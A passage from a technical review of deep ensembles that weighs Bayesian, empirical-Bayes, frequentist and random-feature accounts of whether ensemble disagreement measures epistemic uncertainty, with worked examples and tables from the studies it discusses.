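| One network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 83.4% | 72.0% | 0.334 | 71.0% |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.5% | 0.245 | 75.4% |
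| Ensemble of 50 | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 79.3% | 0.220 | 77.0% |
| Langevin sampling | 91.5% | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.0% | 0.214 | 78.8% |
| Langevin, cyclical with momentum | 92.7% | 0.099 | 89.6% | 80.9% | 0.194 | 76.4% |

The ensemble was closer to the posterior average than variational inference on every measure, as Wilson and Izmailov had argued, and about as close as plain Langevin sampling. The paper says the ensemble was closer than Langevin sampling in total variation on clean images, but its figures show Langevin sampling slightly closer, at 0.110 against 0.115.

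Agreement and total variation both compare averaged predictions, so the test supports the claim about the average but leaves the claim about disagreement largely untested. An ensemble could match the posterior average even if its members disagreed far too much or far too little. Izmailov and colleagues report that, for some test images, the probability a single chain gave the correct class moved between near 1 and near 0. True posterior samples can therefore disagree strongly, but the study does not establish whether ensemble members disagree on the same images or by the same amount.

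The results on distorted images also show that deep ensembles' success under dataset shift, a common argument for the Bayesian interpretation, is poor evidence that they approximate the posterior. HMC was only 70.9% accurate on these images, no better than one ordinary network and well below the ensemble's 77.0%. For this network and prior, the ensemble did better under shift by departing from the posterior average.

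A single HMC chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated minima, yet its predictions varied nearly as much as those from several chains. Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior contains large connected regions whose networks make quite different predictions. The redundancy that Wilson and Izmailov described within a basin may therefore come from fitting a simple Gaussian around one solution, rather than from sampling within one region in general.

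### Which distribution the members come from

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked out the distribution that ordinary members follow. They considered the problem of choosing a whole distribution Q over weights, instead of one set of weights, to minimise

$$L(Q) = \int \ell(\theta)\, dQ(\theta) + \lambda\, D(Q, P)$$

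The first term is the average training loss under Q, and the second is a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution P. If the loss is the NLL summed over the training data, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and λ = 1, then P acts as the prior and the Q that minimises the total is the posterior. Variational inference minimises the same total but restricts Q to simple distributions, such as Gaussians.

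Setting λ to zero removes the penalty. Each network then moves downhill on its own loss, without regard to the prior or to the other networks, which is how a deep ensemble trains. Wild and colleagues proved that the weights of each member converge to the distribution

$$Q_\infty = \sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\, \delta_{m_i}$$

Here mᵢ is a local minimum, δ puts all the probability on that point, and Q₀(Θᵢ) is the chance that random starting weights fall in the basin of mᵢ. The theorem assumes infinitely small training steps and minima that can be listed one by one. Real networks usually have continuous families of minima, but Wild and colleagues argue that the result would still depend on the starting distribution.

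The posterior weights each basin by the probability it contains, and nothing in ordinary training makes those weights equal the chance that a random start leads there. Suppose one basin has 90% of the posterior probability and its networks give some class a probability of 0.95, while another has 10% and its networks give that class 0.35. Suppose also that half of all random starts lead to each basin.

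| Source of the networks | Average prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| Large deep ensemble | 0.65 | 0.090 |

The ensemble finds both basins, but its disagreement is almost three times too large. Wild and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble is not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word". Wilson and Izmailov could answer that they required only a good average, not true posterior samples. The average also depends on the basins' proportions, but researchers can check it against outcomes with a proper scoring rule, which they can't do for the disagreement.

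### A prior fitted to the data

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite verdict because they let the data determine the prior. Empirical Bayes, an established statistical approach, does this by choosing the prior π that gives the training data the highest probability:

$$p_\pi(D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}\left[p(D \mid \theta)\right]$$

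The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior, so the priors that maximize it put all their probability on weights that fit the training data as well as possible. These weights all give the data the same likelihood, c, so by Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to π(θ) × c and therefore equals the prior, π(θ). If M networks have all reached the maximum likelihood, one of the best priors gives each of them a probability of 1/M, and under that prior the ensemble prediction is an exact posterior average.

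The proof assumes that some set of weights reaches the maximum likelihood, that the prior can be any distribution, and that the family of distributions used to approximate the posterior is large enough to contain it. For the result to describe a real ensemble, training must also take every member to the maximum, which may not happen if the user stops training early or penalises large weights. The proof does not contradict Wild and colleagues, who assumed a prior fixed in advance.

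The result justifies the average only in a formal sense, and it does not justify the disagreement at all. Suppose three networks fit the training data equally well but predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for a new input. Each of the following priors is optimal:

| Prior | Average prediction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| All on the network that predicts 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half on 0.1 and half on 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
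| All on the network that predicts 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first two have the same average but very different amounts of disagreement, and the last is an ordinary single network. The theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that such priors may be too strong, because they "trivialize Bayesian inference", and that their result provides no criterion for which optimal prior gives the best uncertainty estimates. They suggest that choosing a more diverse prior might help.

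### Training members to be posterior samples

If the members of an ordinary ensemble are not posterior samples, a change in training might make them so. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proposed such a change for programs that learn by trial and error and need to explore unfamiliar situations. Before the program has found any reward, every member of an ordinary ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere. The members then agree, so no disagreement prompts the program to explore.

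Their procedure builds each member as follows:

1. Give a network random starting weights, as usual.
2. Make a noisy version of the training data, by adding random noise to the outcomes or by drawing a bootstrap sample.
3. Draw a random function, such as a second network with random weights, and freeze it. This is the member's prior function.
4. Train the first network so that the sum of its output and the prior function fits the noisy data.
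5. Use that sum as the member's prediction.

Each member's trained network learns to cancel its prior function near the training data. Elsewhere, training doesn't force it to, so the members' different prior functions can make their predictions differ.

Osband and colleagues proved that a version of this is exact for linear models, where f(x) = xᵀθ. The prior on the weights must be Gaussian with variance λ, and the noise in the outcomes must be Gaussian with a known variance σ². For each member, the user draws weights θ̃ from the prior, adds fresh noise of variance σ² to every outcome to get ỹᵢ, and finds the θ that minimises

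$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\tilde y_i - (f_{\tilde\theta}+f_\theta)(x_i)\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

When the prior mean is zero, the sum θ̃ + θ is an exact draw from the posterior.

The simplest case has one unknown number, with a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1, and one measurement of 2 with a noise variance of 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior with mean 1 and variance 1/2. In the procedure, each member independently draws θ̃ with mean 0 and ỹ with mean 2, both with variance 1. The minimisation gives θ̃ + θ = (θ̃ + ỹ)/2, which has mean 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, matching the posterior. Removing either the added noise or the prior function would reduce the variance to 1/4. If both were removed, every member would predict exactly 1 and the disagreement would be zero.

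The proof does not extend to neural networks, and Osband and colleagues call the linear case a "sanity check". Some experimental support comes from *The Neural Testbed*, where adding prior functions clearly improved an ensemble's joint predictions. This suggests that the prior functions supplied something missing from the ordinary members' disagreement.

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He et al., 2020) extends the idea to extremely wide networks. As a network's width grows without limit, training changes its predictions almost as it would a linear model's. A function called the neural tangent kernel determines how much fitting one input moves the prediction for another. For the trained members to be posterior samples, their predictions before training must vary according to the same kernel. Ordinary starting weights do not meet this condition, and how much the members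 of an ordinary ensemble disagree depends on the scale of those weights. The method therefore adds to each member a random, untrained function that supplies the missing variation. The trained members are guaranteed to be posterior samples only in the limit of infinite width.

Repulsive ensembles train their members together and push them apart. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (D'Angelo and Fortuin, 2021) derives this push from the same kind of minimisation over distributions that Wild and colleagues later used. When the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the direction of steepest descent contains the term ∇ log q, where q is the density of members around a given point. This term moves members out of crowded regions. Because q is unknown, D'Angelo and Fortuin estimate the term from the members' current positions.

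Wild and colleagues tested two modifications of their own. The first adds random noise and a prior to each member's training, and its members become samples from the posterior as training time grows without limit. The second also makes the members repel one another. As training time and the number of members both grow without limit, it converges to the distribution that is best under a different penalty, so it does not target the ordinary posterior.

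Neither modification reliably beat a plain ensemble. On eight regression datasets, the plain ensemble had the lowest average NLL on three, the noisy version on three and the repulsive version on two. These results are weak evidence about well-tuned methods because some scores were very poor. On the Wine data, for example, the best NLL was 7.13, compared with 0.94 for the 2017 ensemble.

A toy problem offers a plausible explanation. Wild and colleagues placed 20 members on a loss curve with 2,000 equally deep minima and gave all three methods the same starting points. Each member fell into the same minimum under all three methods, and 16 of the 20 were alone in theirs. Noise moved members around inside a minimum without carrying them to another, and they were too far apart for repulsion to matter. For an ensemble of five or ten large networks, guarantees that assume unlimited time and members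 may have little practical effect.

### The frequentist account

Frequentist statistics treats the right weights as fixed and attributes uncertainty to the data, which could have come out differently. In October 2025, Jain and Bates used this approach to explain why disagreement might measure epistemic uncertainty. They defined epistemic uncertainty as the mutual information between the outcome and the model's parameters, given the input and the training data.

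This is a Bayesian quantity, but they proved that for a large number of training examples n it is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k}$$

where pₖ is the true probability of class k and σₖ²/n is the variance of its estimate. Doubling the data therefore halves the epistemic uncertainty. Their main theorem concerns a bootstrap estimate, the mutual information across models fitted to randomly reweighted copies of the training data. As n grows, the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian quantity approaches 1. In a simple logistic regression, where they could sample the posterior accurately, the two agreed closely.

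The theorem needs 12 assumptions. The two most demanding are that some setting of the parameters describes the data exactly and that the data can identify that setting. Jain and Bates accept that both are doubtful for deep networks. Other assumptions require a smooth model, a prior that does not exclude the right parameters, and a fitting procedure that comes very close to the best fit.

To connect the theorem with ensembles, they split the bootstrap estimate into two parts. The first is the variation between reweighted datasets, after averaging over the networks trained on each. The second is the variation due to the randomness of training. An ordinary ensemble measures the same kind of randomness, but on the original data. The table gives the slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs, with the second part of the bootstrap estimate as the unit.

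| Task | Networks per dataset | Variation between datasets | Ordinary ensemble's estimate | Rank correlation of ensemble and training randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet, reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 4 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions, 900 training images | 10 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles, fine-tuned language model | 10 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

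These slopes put the ensemble's estimate at roughly 78% of the full bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10, 61% on ImageNet, 54% on the skin lesions and 62% on the news articles. The true shares may be higher, because an average over only four or ten networks still contains some training randomness, which inflates the measured variation between datasets. But the CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 passes and averaged 83% accuracy, and longer training might have left less randomness between them.

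Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work because they capture most of an estimate that is correct for large datasets. They also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce prediction uncertainty more than collecting more data would. Adding members makes the average less dependent on chance, but it does not make the members agree more.

Their conclusion also relies on both a theorem and experiments that do not meet its conditions. If the data identify the right parameters and training comes close enough to the best fit, all networks trained on the same dataset must make almost the same predictions. Training randomness would then contribute almost nothing, so an ordinary ensemble would show almost no epistemic uncertainty, and the bootstrap estimate would come almost entirely from differences between datasets. The experiments showed the reverse. The theorem therefore cannot show that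 the disagreement has the right size. The high rank correlations show only that networks tend to disagree on the same inputs when the training examples are reweighted.

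## The objection that one larger network does the same

Jain and Bates traced most of their uncertainty estimate to the randomness of training. If larger networks are less sensitive to that randomness, enlarging an ensemble's members would reduce their disagreement without any more data. In 2022 Abe and colleagues found no evidence that an ensemble estimates uncertainty or handles dataset shift better than a single larger network with equally good predictions.

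They trained five copies each of ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They also used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from other researchers. Their shifted images came from CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers repeated the procedures behind the original datasets, and from CINIC-10, which has CIFAR-10's ten classes but takes its pictures from ImageNet. They also tested artificially distorted images.

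### Disagreement between equally uncertain members

Abe and colleagues measured disagreement by V, the variance of the members' probabilities. They measured the uncertainty of a single prediction by

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2$$

This is zero when one class has all the probability and 0.9 when ten classes are equally likely. Because a variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, the uncertainty of the ensemble prediction splits exactly into two parts:

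$$U(\bar p) = V + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m)$$

Disagreement was higher on shifted images, as earlier studies had found. But shifted images also make each network less certain on its own, and uncertain members have more room to disagree. To learn whether disagreement adds anything, a researcher has to compare images on which the members are equally uncertain on average. The figures in this table are invented:

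| Members' average uncertainty | Share of ordinary images | Share of shifted images | Disagreement, ordinary | Disagreement, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 10% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All images | 100% | 100% | 0.019 | 0.055 |

Overall disagreement nearly triples under shift, but within each of the first two rows it is the same for ordinary and shifted images. The total rises only because the shifted set has more images that each member is uncertain about. Disagreement therefore adds no information about whether an image is shifted if we already know the members' average uncertainty.

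The real results were similar. For each ensemble, Abe and colleagues fitted one curve of disagreement against average uncertainty for ordinary images and another for shifted ones, then compared the areas under the two curves. In their main examples the areas differed by about 1%. They also shuffled the ordinary and shifted images together 100 times to see how large a difference could arise by chance, and many of the real differences were no larger. Measuring disagreement by mutual information instead of variance led to the same conclusion. The few exceptions, such as one design under the heaviest random noise, followed no pattern across designs or distortions.

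Abe and colleagues found different behavior in a Gaussian process, which they fitted to 25 points between 0 and 5, with noise that varied from input to input. Among inputs with the same amount of noise, its posterior variance was much higher between −5 and 0, where it had no data, than between 0 and 5. They concluded against treating ensemble members as true posterior samples and advised caution in using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

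One reply is that holding the members' uncertainty fixed may remove part of the signal. The quantity held fixed in the Gaussian process example was pure noise, but a classifier's own uncertainty reflects more than noise. Wimmer and colleagues found that members' average entropy fell as the training set grew, although the noise in the images stayed the same. If unfamiliar images raise both the members' uncertainty and their disagreement, comparing only equally uncertain images hides some of the rise in disagreement. The test is therefore good evidence that disagreement adds little to the members' own uncertainty as a sign of shift, but not that disagreement fails to respond to unfamiliar images.

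*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that part of the link between the two quantities is arithmetic. If five members give two classes average probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their probabilities for the rarer class must add up to 0.05. They disagree most when one member assigns that class 0.05 and the others assign it zero. Even then, the mutual information is only 0.016 nats, while the average entropy is 0.040. A confident ensemble of this size therefore cannot combine much disagreement with very little entropy. The restriction applies only when the average entropy is at most (ln 2)/M, or 0.139 nats for five members, so it cannot explain why the curves also match at higher levels of uncertainty. The proof covers two classes, and simulations support the same limit for more than two.

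The shifts were also fairly moderate, since all the test images belonged to classes the networks had learned. The letters and house numbers in earlier experiments were much stranger inputs. Christensen and colleagues came closer to those experiments by training on seven classes of CIFAR-10 or MNIST and using the other three as unfamiliar inputs. The members' average entropy often detected the unfamiliar classes better than mutual information did, so the weakness is not limited to mild shifts.

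### Averaging and widening improve the same predictions

The variance of the members' probabilities equals the improvement in Brier score from averaging them. Abe and colleagues used this fact to ask what disagreement measures. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of the same depth. The two had equal Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1.

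For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the images that gained from averaging were mostly the ones that gained from a wider network. They found a similar result on CINIC-10 when they compared the same wide network with an ensemble of a different design, VGG-11.

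Some of this correlation is automatic, because both improvements start from the same ResNet-18 score. If the three models' scores varied independently and by equal amounts, the correlation would already be 0.5. As a control, Abe and colleagues replaced the ensemble with a second single network, or the wide network with a second ensemble. They could not statistically distinguish the resulting patterns from the original one. An ensemble and a wide network therefore seem to resemble each other about as closely as two ensembles do, although the test does not rule out a difference.

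They concluded that disagreement estimates how much a prediction would improve with a larger network. Some researchers would count this as epistemic uncertainty, since a better model would remove it. But the wide network had the same training data as the ensemble, so disagreement that predicts the wide network's improvements cannot measure only what the data leave undetermined.

### Effective robustness

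Ensembles do better than their members on both shifted and ordinary data. Across many single networks, accuracy on ordinary images largely predicts accuracy on shifted ones. To separate the two gains, Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced the term effective robustness, which means doing better on shifted images than this relationship predicts.

Suppose single networks with a 5% error rate on ordinary images have a 12% error rate on shifted ones, and those with 4% have 10%. An ensemble that lowers the ordinary error from 5% to 4% should then have a 10% error rate on shifted images. It is effectively robust only if its error on them is below 10%.

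Abe and colleagues plotted hundreds of ensembles and single networks in this way and found that both followed the same trend for accuracy, NLL and Brier score. A straight line relating error on ImageNet to error on ImageNetV2 accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the latter, whether they fitted it to single networks or to ensembles. The CIFAR-10 figures are less reliable because the paper prints identical regression results for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1, which must be a copying error.

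The result was the same for ensembles that mixed different designs, and for Monte Carlo dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO. Calibration was less regular. Expected calibration error on ordinary images was a poor guide to the error on shifted images, and ensembles had some advantage on this measure on CIFAR-10.1. When images were heavily distorted, the single networks' results also no longer followed a clear line, though they still overlapped with those of the ensembles.

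This need not contradict the 2019 benchmark, in which Ovadia and colleagues doubled the width of a single network and could not reproduce the ensemble's advantage on distorted images. Abe and colleagues compared models that performed equally well on clean images, whatever their size. The wider networks of 2019 did not match the ensemble on clean images, so the 2022 trend gives no reason to expect them to match it on distorted ones.

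Together, the studies suggest that a single network can be as robust as an ensemble if it is equally good on ordinary data. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a network is "not always straightforward" and still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model. Ensembling only requires the user to repeat a training procedure that already works. Sometimes, though, a single network does well without being larger. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that the best individual runs sometimes nearly matched or beat the whole ensemble's NLL.

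### A theory of wide models

Two of the researchers behind the 2022 experiments later looked for a mathematical explanation. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied random-feature regression, a simplified neural network that predicts

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \theta_i\, \phi(\omega_i, x)$$

Each feature φ(ωᵢ, x) is a function with random settings ωᵢ that stay fixed during training. The model is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer of D units in which training adjusts only the last layer's weights, θᵢ. It is overparameterised when D exceeds the number of training examples, N. Many choices of θ then fit the data exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The members of an ensemble share the training data but draw different random features.

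As D grows, the randomness of the features averages out and the model approaches a fixed function:

$$h_\infty(x) = k(x)^\top K^{-1} y$$

The kernel k(x, x′) is the average of φ(ω, x)φ(ω, x′) over the random settings. The matrix K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of training inputs, k(x) contains its values between x and each training input, and y contains the training outcomes.

To see how a narrower model relates to this limit, take the value of one feature at a new input x. Linear regression can predict part of that value from the feature's values at the training inputs. Call what remains ρᵢ(x). The model reproduces the training outcomes exactly, so the predictable parts always add up to h_∞(x), and

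$$h(x) = h_\infty(x) + \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\rho_i(x)$$

If the features are Gaussian, the remainders are independent of everything that determined θ, and the last term averages to zero. An infinite ensemble of narrow models therefore makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. It follows that the variance between members is

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\left[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\right]$$

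Disagreement is then the expected squared change in a member's prediction when the model becomes infinitely wide. This matches the pattern in the 2022 experiments, where averaging and widening improved predictions on the same images.

Dern and colleagues overstate the result when they say the equality is exact for almost any random features, because a remainder can be uncorrelated with the training features without being independent of them. Suppose there is one training input, with outcome 1, and each feature's values at the training input and the new input are either (1, 2) or (2, −1), with equal probability. The products of these pairs, 2 and −2, average to zero, so an infinitely wide model predicts 0. A model with two such features predicts 2 a quarter of the time, −0.5 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so an infinite ensemble of these models predicts 0.375. With 200 features per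 model, the gap would be only about 0.002, so the equality is a good approximation for wide models. In simulations with 200 features and six training points, the average of 10,000 models looked the same as the infinitely wide model.

The theory also covers ensembles and single models with the same limited number of features in total. The variance of a random-feature model is roughly inversely proportional to its number of features. Averaging M members divides the variance by M, and giving one model M times as many features does roughly the same. The two should therefore have similar errors, and in the simulations they did. A formal bound on the difference is less helpful because it contains a term that does not shrink as the models get wider.

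### Disagreement and the Gaussian process

For Gaussian features, Dern and colleagues give an exact formula for disagreement:

$$\mathrm{Var}[h(x)] = \frac{y^\top K^{-1} y}{D - N - 1}\,\left(k(x,x) - k(x)^\top K^{-1} k(x)\right)$$

The factor in brackets is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with the same kernel. It is zero at the training inputs and larger at inputs about which the training data provide little information. Since the fraction in front is the same for every x, ranking inputs by disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by this variance.

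The size of the disagreement, however, depends on the number of features. With six training examples, going from 200 features to 400 cuts the disagreement by about half, even though the posterior variance, which measures the uncertainty the data leave, stays the same. The ratio of disagreement to posterior variance also depends on the training outcomes y, which have no effect on the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel.

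For other features, even the ranking can be wrong. Dern and colleagues construct two inputs with the same posterior variance but ensemble variances that differ by a factor of 16/9. In their simulations with ReLU features, a common type that outputs zero for negative values, the ensemble's variance also differed visibly from the posterior variance. The Gaussian assumption is unrealistic for such features. When there are more training inputs than input dimensions, a feature's values at those inputs can determine its random settings and therefore its value everywhere else, which leaves no independent randomness at the new input.

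It is uncertain how far this applies to deep ensembles, because ordinary networks learn their features and these models do not. Dern and colleagues also trained small neural networks on 12,000 California house prices. Ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters were similarly accurate, as predicted. But two large ensembles with different starting weights resembled each other in their errors more than two large single networks did, whereas the theory predicts no difference. The researchers suspect that large networks are less stable to train, but did not investigate this. At least in this experiment, averaging several networks seems to have removed more of the randomness of training than widening a single network did.

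### When an ensemble is worth its cost

Theisen and colleagues offer a way to judge whether more members are likely to help. Let R be the members' disagreement rate divided by their average error rate. Besides capping the proportion of errors that majority voting removes, R sets a minimum under the same mild condition:

$$\frac{2(K-1)}{K}R - \frac{3K-4}{K} \;\le\; \text{proportion removed} \;\le\; R$$

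With two classes, the proportion lies between R − 1 and R. With ten classes, the lower limit is positive only when R is above about 1.44. A user can train two networks, estimate R on labelled held-out examples, and use the estimate to decide whether to train more.

In tests by Theisen and colleagues, an ensemble of 25 separately pretrained BERT language models had an R below 1 on all seven text tasks, and voting helped little. Seligmann and colleagues had blamed shared pretrained weights for the failure of their text ensembles, but separate pretraining did not solve the problem. Theisen and colleagues point instead to the models' large size relative to their training sets, which makes it easy to fit the data exactly. Networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which do not fit the training data exactly, had an R above 1 and gained much more from voting. The case for a single network is therefore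 strongest when the models fit their training data exactly. These results cover only error rates, so they do not show how averaging affects the predicted probabilities.

### Evidence from language models

Recent work on language models challenges the claim that a larger network can always replace an ensemble. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited the training text to 200 million tokens, or word pieces, and allowed unlimited computation. They tuned single models of four sizes, from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to the models' NLL on held-out text. The curve predicts a limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, the predicted limit was 3.34, or 3.27 when the members' settings were tuned for ensembling. An ensemble of only three members was enough to beat the single-model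 limit of 3.43.

The limits are extrapolations, but repeating the runs moved them by at most 0.02, much less than the gap. The theorem for random features does not strictly apply here, because it assumes little or no regularisation, and these models needed up to 30 times the usual penalty on large weights. Kim and colleagues cite a possible explanation by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. If any one of several features of the data is enough to get most answers right, a single network tends to learn only one of them, while separate members may learn different ones. Random-feature models cannot show this effect, because they do not learn features.

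Kim and colleagues also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and still beat the limit for single models. A single network no larger than the ensemble's members can therefore hold most of what the ensemble learned, but ordinary training on the same text did not produce such a network.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared ensembles of two or three models with one larger model at the same total size or training compute. As the models grew, the benefit of averaging shrank roughly in proportion to N^−0.08 to N^−0.20, where N is now the number of parameters, and the benefit of using a larger model shrank faster. They therefore predict that ensembles will win beyond some size, and present this as evidence against Abe and colleagues' conclusion. This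 is still mostly a prediction, because most of the ensembles they measured had a higher loss than the larger model, although the gap narrowed with size. Some ensembles did win on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas.

Their results on what disagreement measures are closer to the 2022 results. They divide the members' average avoidable loss into a part that averaging removes, which they use to measure disagreement, and a part that remains in the ensemble. The remaining part includes mistakes that all the members share, so disagreement cannot reveal it. In their small character-level models, disagreement fell as the models grew, but after an early stage it changed little with more training data. If disagreement mainly measured a lack of data, more data should have reduced it, as it did in the El Niño forecasts of McAfee and Barnes.

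Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested how well disagreement identifies poor predictions. They estimated the avoidable error in each context as the distance between a model's prediction and a separate reference model's prediction. For the Qwen family, the reference model had 72 billion parameters. For the larger public models, disagreement predicted this distance better than a single model's entropy did, so it can add information that one model's uncertainty lacks. But because the reference was usually much larger, the result also fits the view that disagreement measures how far a prediction would move with more capacity.

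## Cases where disagreement disappears or follows the starting weights

If disagreement measures what the training data leave unknown, the members of an ensemble should disagree wherever the data don't determine the answer. In June 2026 Young tested this on problems simple enough that the correct amount of epistemic uncertainty can be calculated exactly. In one problem, the members came to agree almost perfectly about a question they could not answer. In another, how much they disagreed depended on the size of their starting weights.

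### A question that more data cannot answer

Suppose every training example comes from region 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. In region 1, every label equals a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The task is to predict a label in region 1. Examples from region 0 carry no information about J, so even after a million of them, the probability of each label in region 1 is still 1/2. A single observation from region 1 would reveal J and therefore every other label there.

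Two common accounts of epistemic uncertainty conflict in this case. The standard measure is mutual information, here between the hidden bit J and the label. The prediction has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and knowing J would remove all of it, so the measure counts all the uncertainty as epistemic and none as aleatoric. Kendall and Gal define epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data would explain away, but more training data removes none of the uncertainty here. If all uncertainty is either aleatoric or epistemic, their definition makes it aleatoric. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

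An obvious reply is that "enough data" includes data from region 1. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but only by making whether the uncertainty is reducible depend on which data someone can collect. More of the same data would then remove one part of epistemic uncertainty, and only data from elsewhere would remove the other.

Young does not claim that the underlying idea is new. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already asked what "reducible" means, and *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) argues that where uncertainty comes from is separate from whether it can be reduced. For example, different guidelines can reduce variation between human annotators, even though that variation seems to belong to the data. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* adds that mutual information is only an estimate of how much uncertainty could be removed in the long run,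 and can be far off.

Few researchers would defend the literal definition, but Young argues that their methods still rely on it. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples of the usual kind. Researchers also validate uncertainty estimates by showing that the estimates decrease as the training set grows. In the two-region problem, the extra examples would be wasted and a correct estimate would fail the validation.

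The problem can occur even when the training data include some relevant examples. In a noisy version, labels in region 1 match J only 90% of the time, which leaves 0.368 nats of epistemic uncertainty. If one training example in a million comes from region 1, more data will eventually remove this uncertainty, but Young's bound implies that at least 0.092 nats, a quarter of the original amount, remain after 780,000 examples.

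More data can increase epistemic uncertainty. Young compares two hypotheses that agree wherever there are training data and differ elsewhere. Increasing the training set from 2 examples to 32 raised the epistemic uncertainty at a point outside the data from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The new examples made the two hypotheses' predictions at that point differ more, but gave no evidence about which hypothesis was right.

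### Disagreement inherited from the starting weights

An ordinary deep ensemble trains on one dataset, which an overparameterised network can fit exactly in many ways. Young analyses the linear case, in which the model predicts xᵀw, has more weights than training examples, and learns by gradient descent on squared error from noiseless data. Each member's starting weights w₀ are independent Gaussian values with standard deviation α.

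The gradient of the loss is

$$\sum_i (x_i^\top w - y_i)\,x_i$$

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can move the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. Any part of w₀ perpendicular to all of them never changes. Let P be the projection that keeps only the perpendicular part. The trained weights are then

$$w_\infty = P w_0 + w_{\text{fit}}$$

where w_fit depends on the data and is the same for every member. At a query x, the members' predictions differ only through xᵀPw₀, so their variance is

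$$\alpha^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$$

For comparison, take a Bayesian whose prior gives each weight a mean of 0 and a variance of τ². The noiseless data fix the weights in the directions they span and leave the prior unchanged in the others. The posterior variance at the query is therefore

$$\tau^2 \lVert P x \rVert^2$$

Both variance formulas contain the squared length of the part of the query outside the training data, but the ensemble multiplies it by α² and the posterior multiplies it by τ². The ensemble's variance is therefore wrong by a factor of (α/τ)².

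The smallest example has two weights and one training input, (1, 0). The prediction is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so training sets w₁ to the observed outcome and leaves w₂ unchanged. At the query (0, 1), each member predicts its own starting value of w₂. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, the ensemble's variance is 0.01 and the posterior variance is 1, so an interval based on the ensemble would be a tenth as wide as it should be. With α = 3, the ensemble's variance would be nine times too large.

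Young confirmed the formula with ensembles of 256 linear models, each with 60 weights and 20 training examples. Over starting scales from about 0.03 to 10, the measured variance differed from the formula's prediction by a median of 1.9%. It matched the posterior variance only when α equaled τ.

The "true" variance here depends on the prior, so the ensemble's variance in the example would be exactly right for someone with good reason to choose τ = 0.1. But engineers usually choose the scale of the starting weights to make training run smoothly, rather than to express a belief about the answer. Other training settings would also affect the disagreement. For example, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, would reduce it by shrinking w₂ towards zero during training.

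Extremely wide neural networks follow a similar rule. For networks trained to convergence on squared error, *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* gives the final prediction as

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(y - f_0(X)\big)$$

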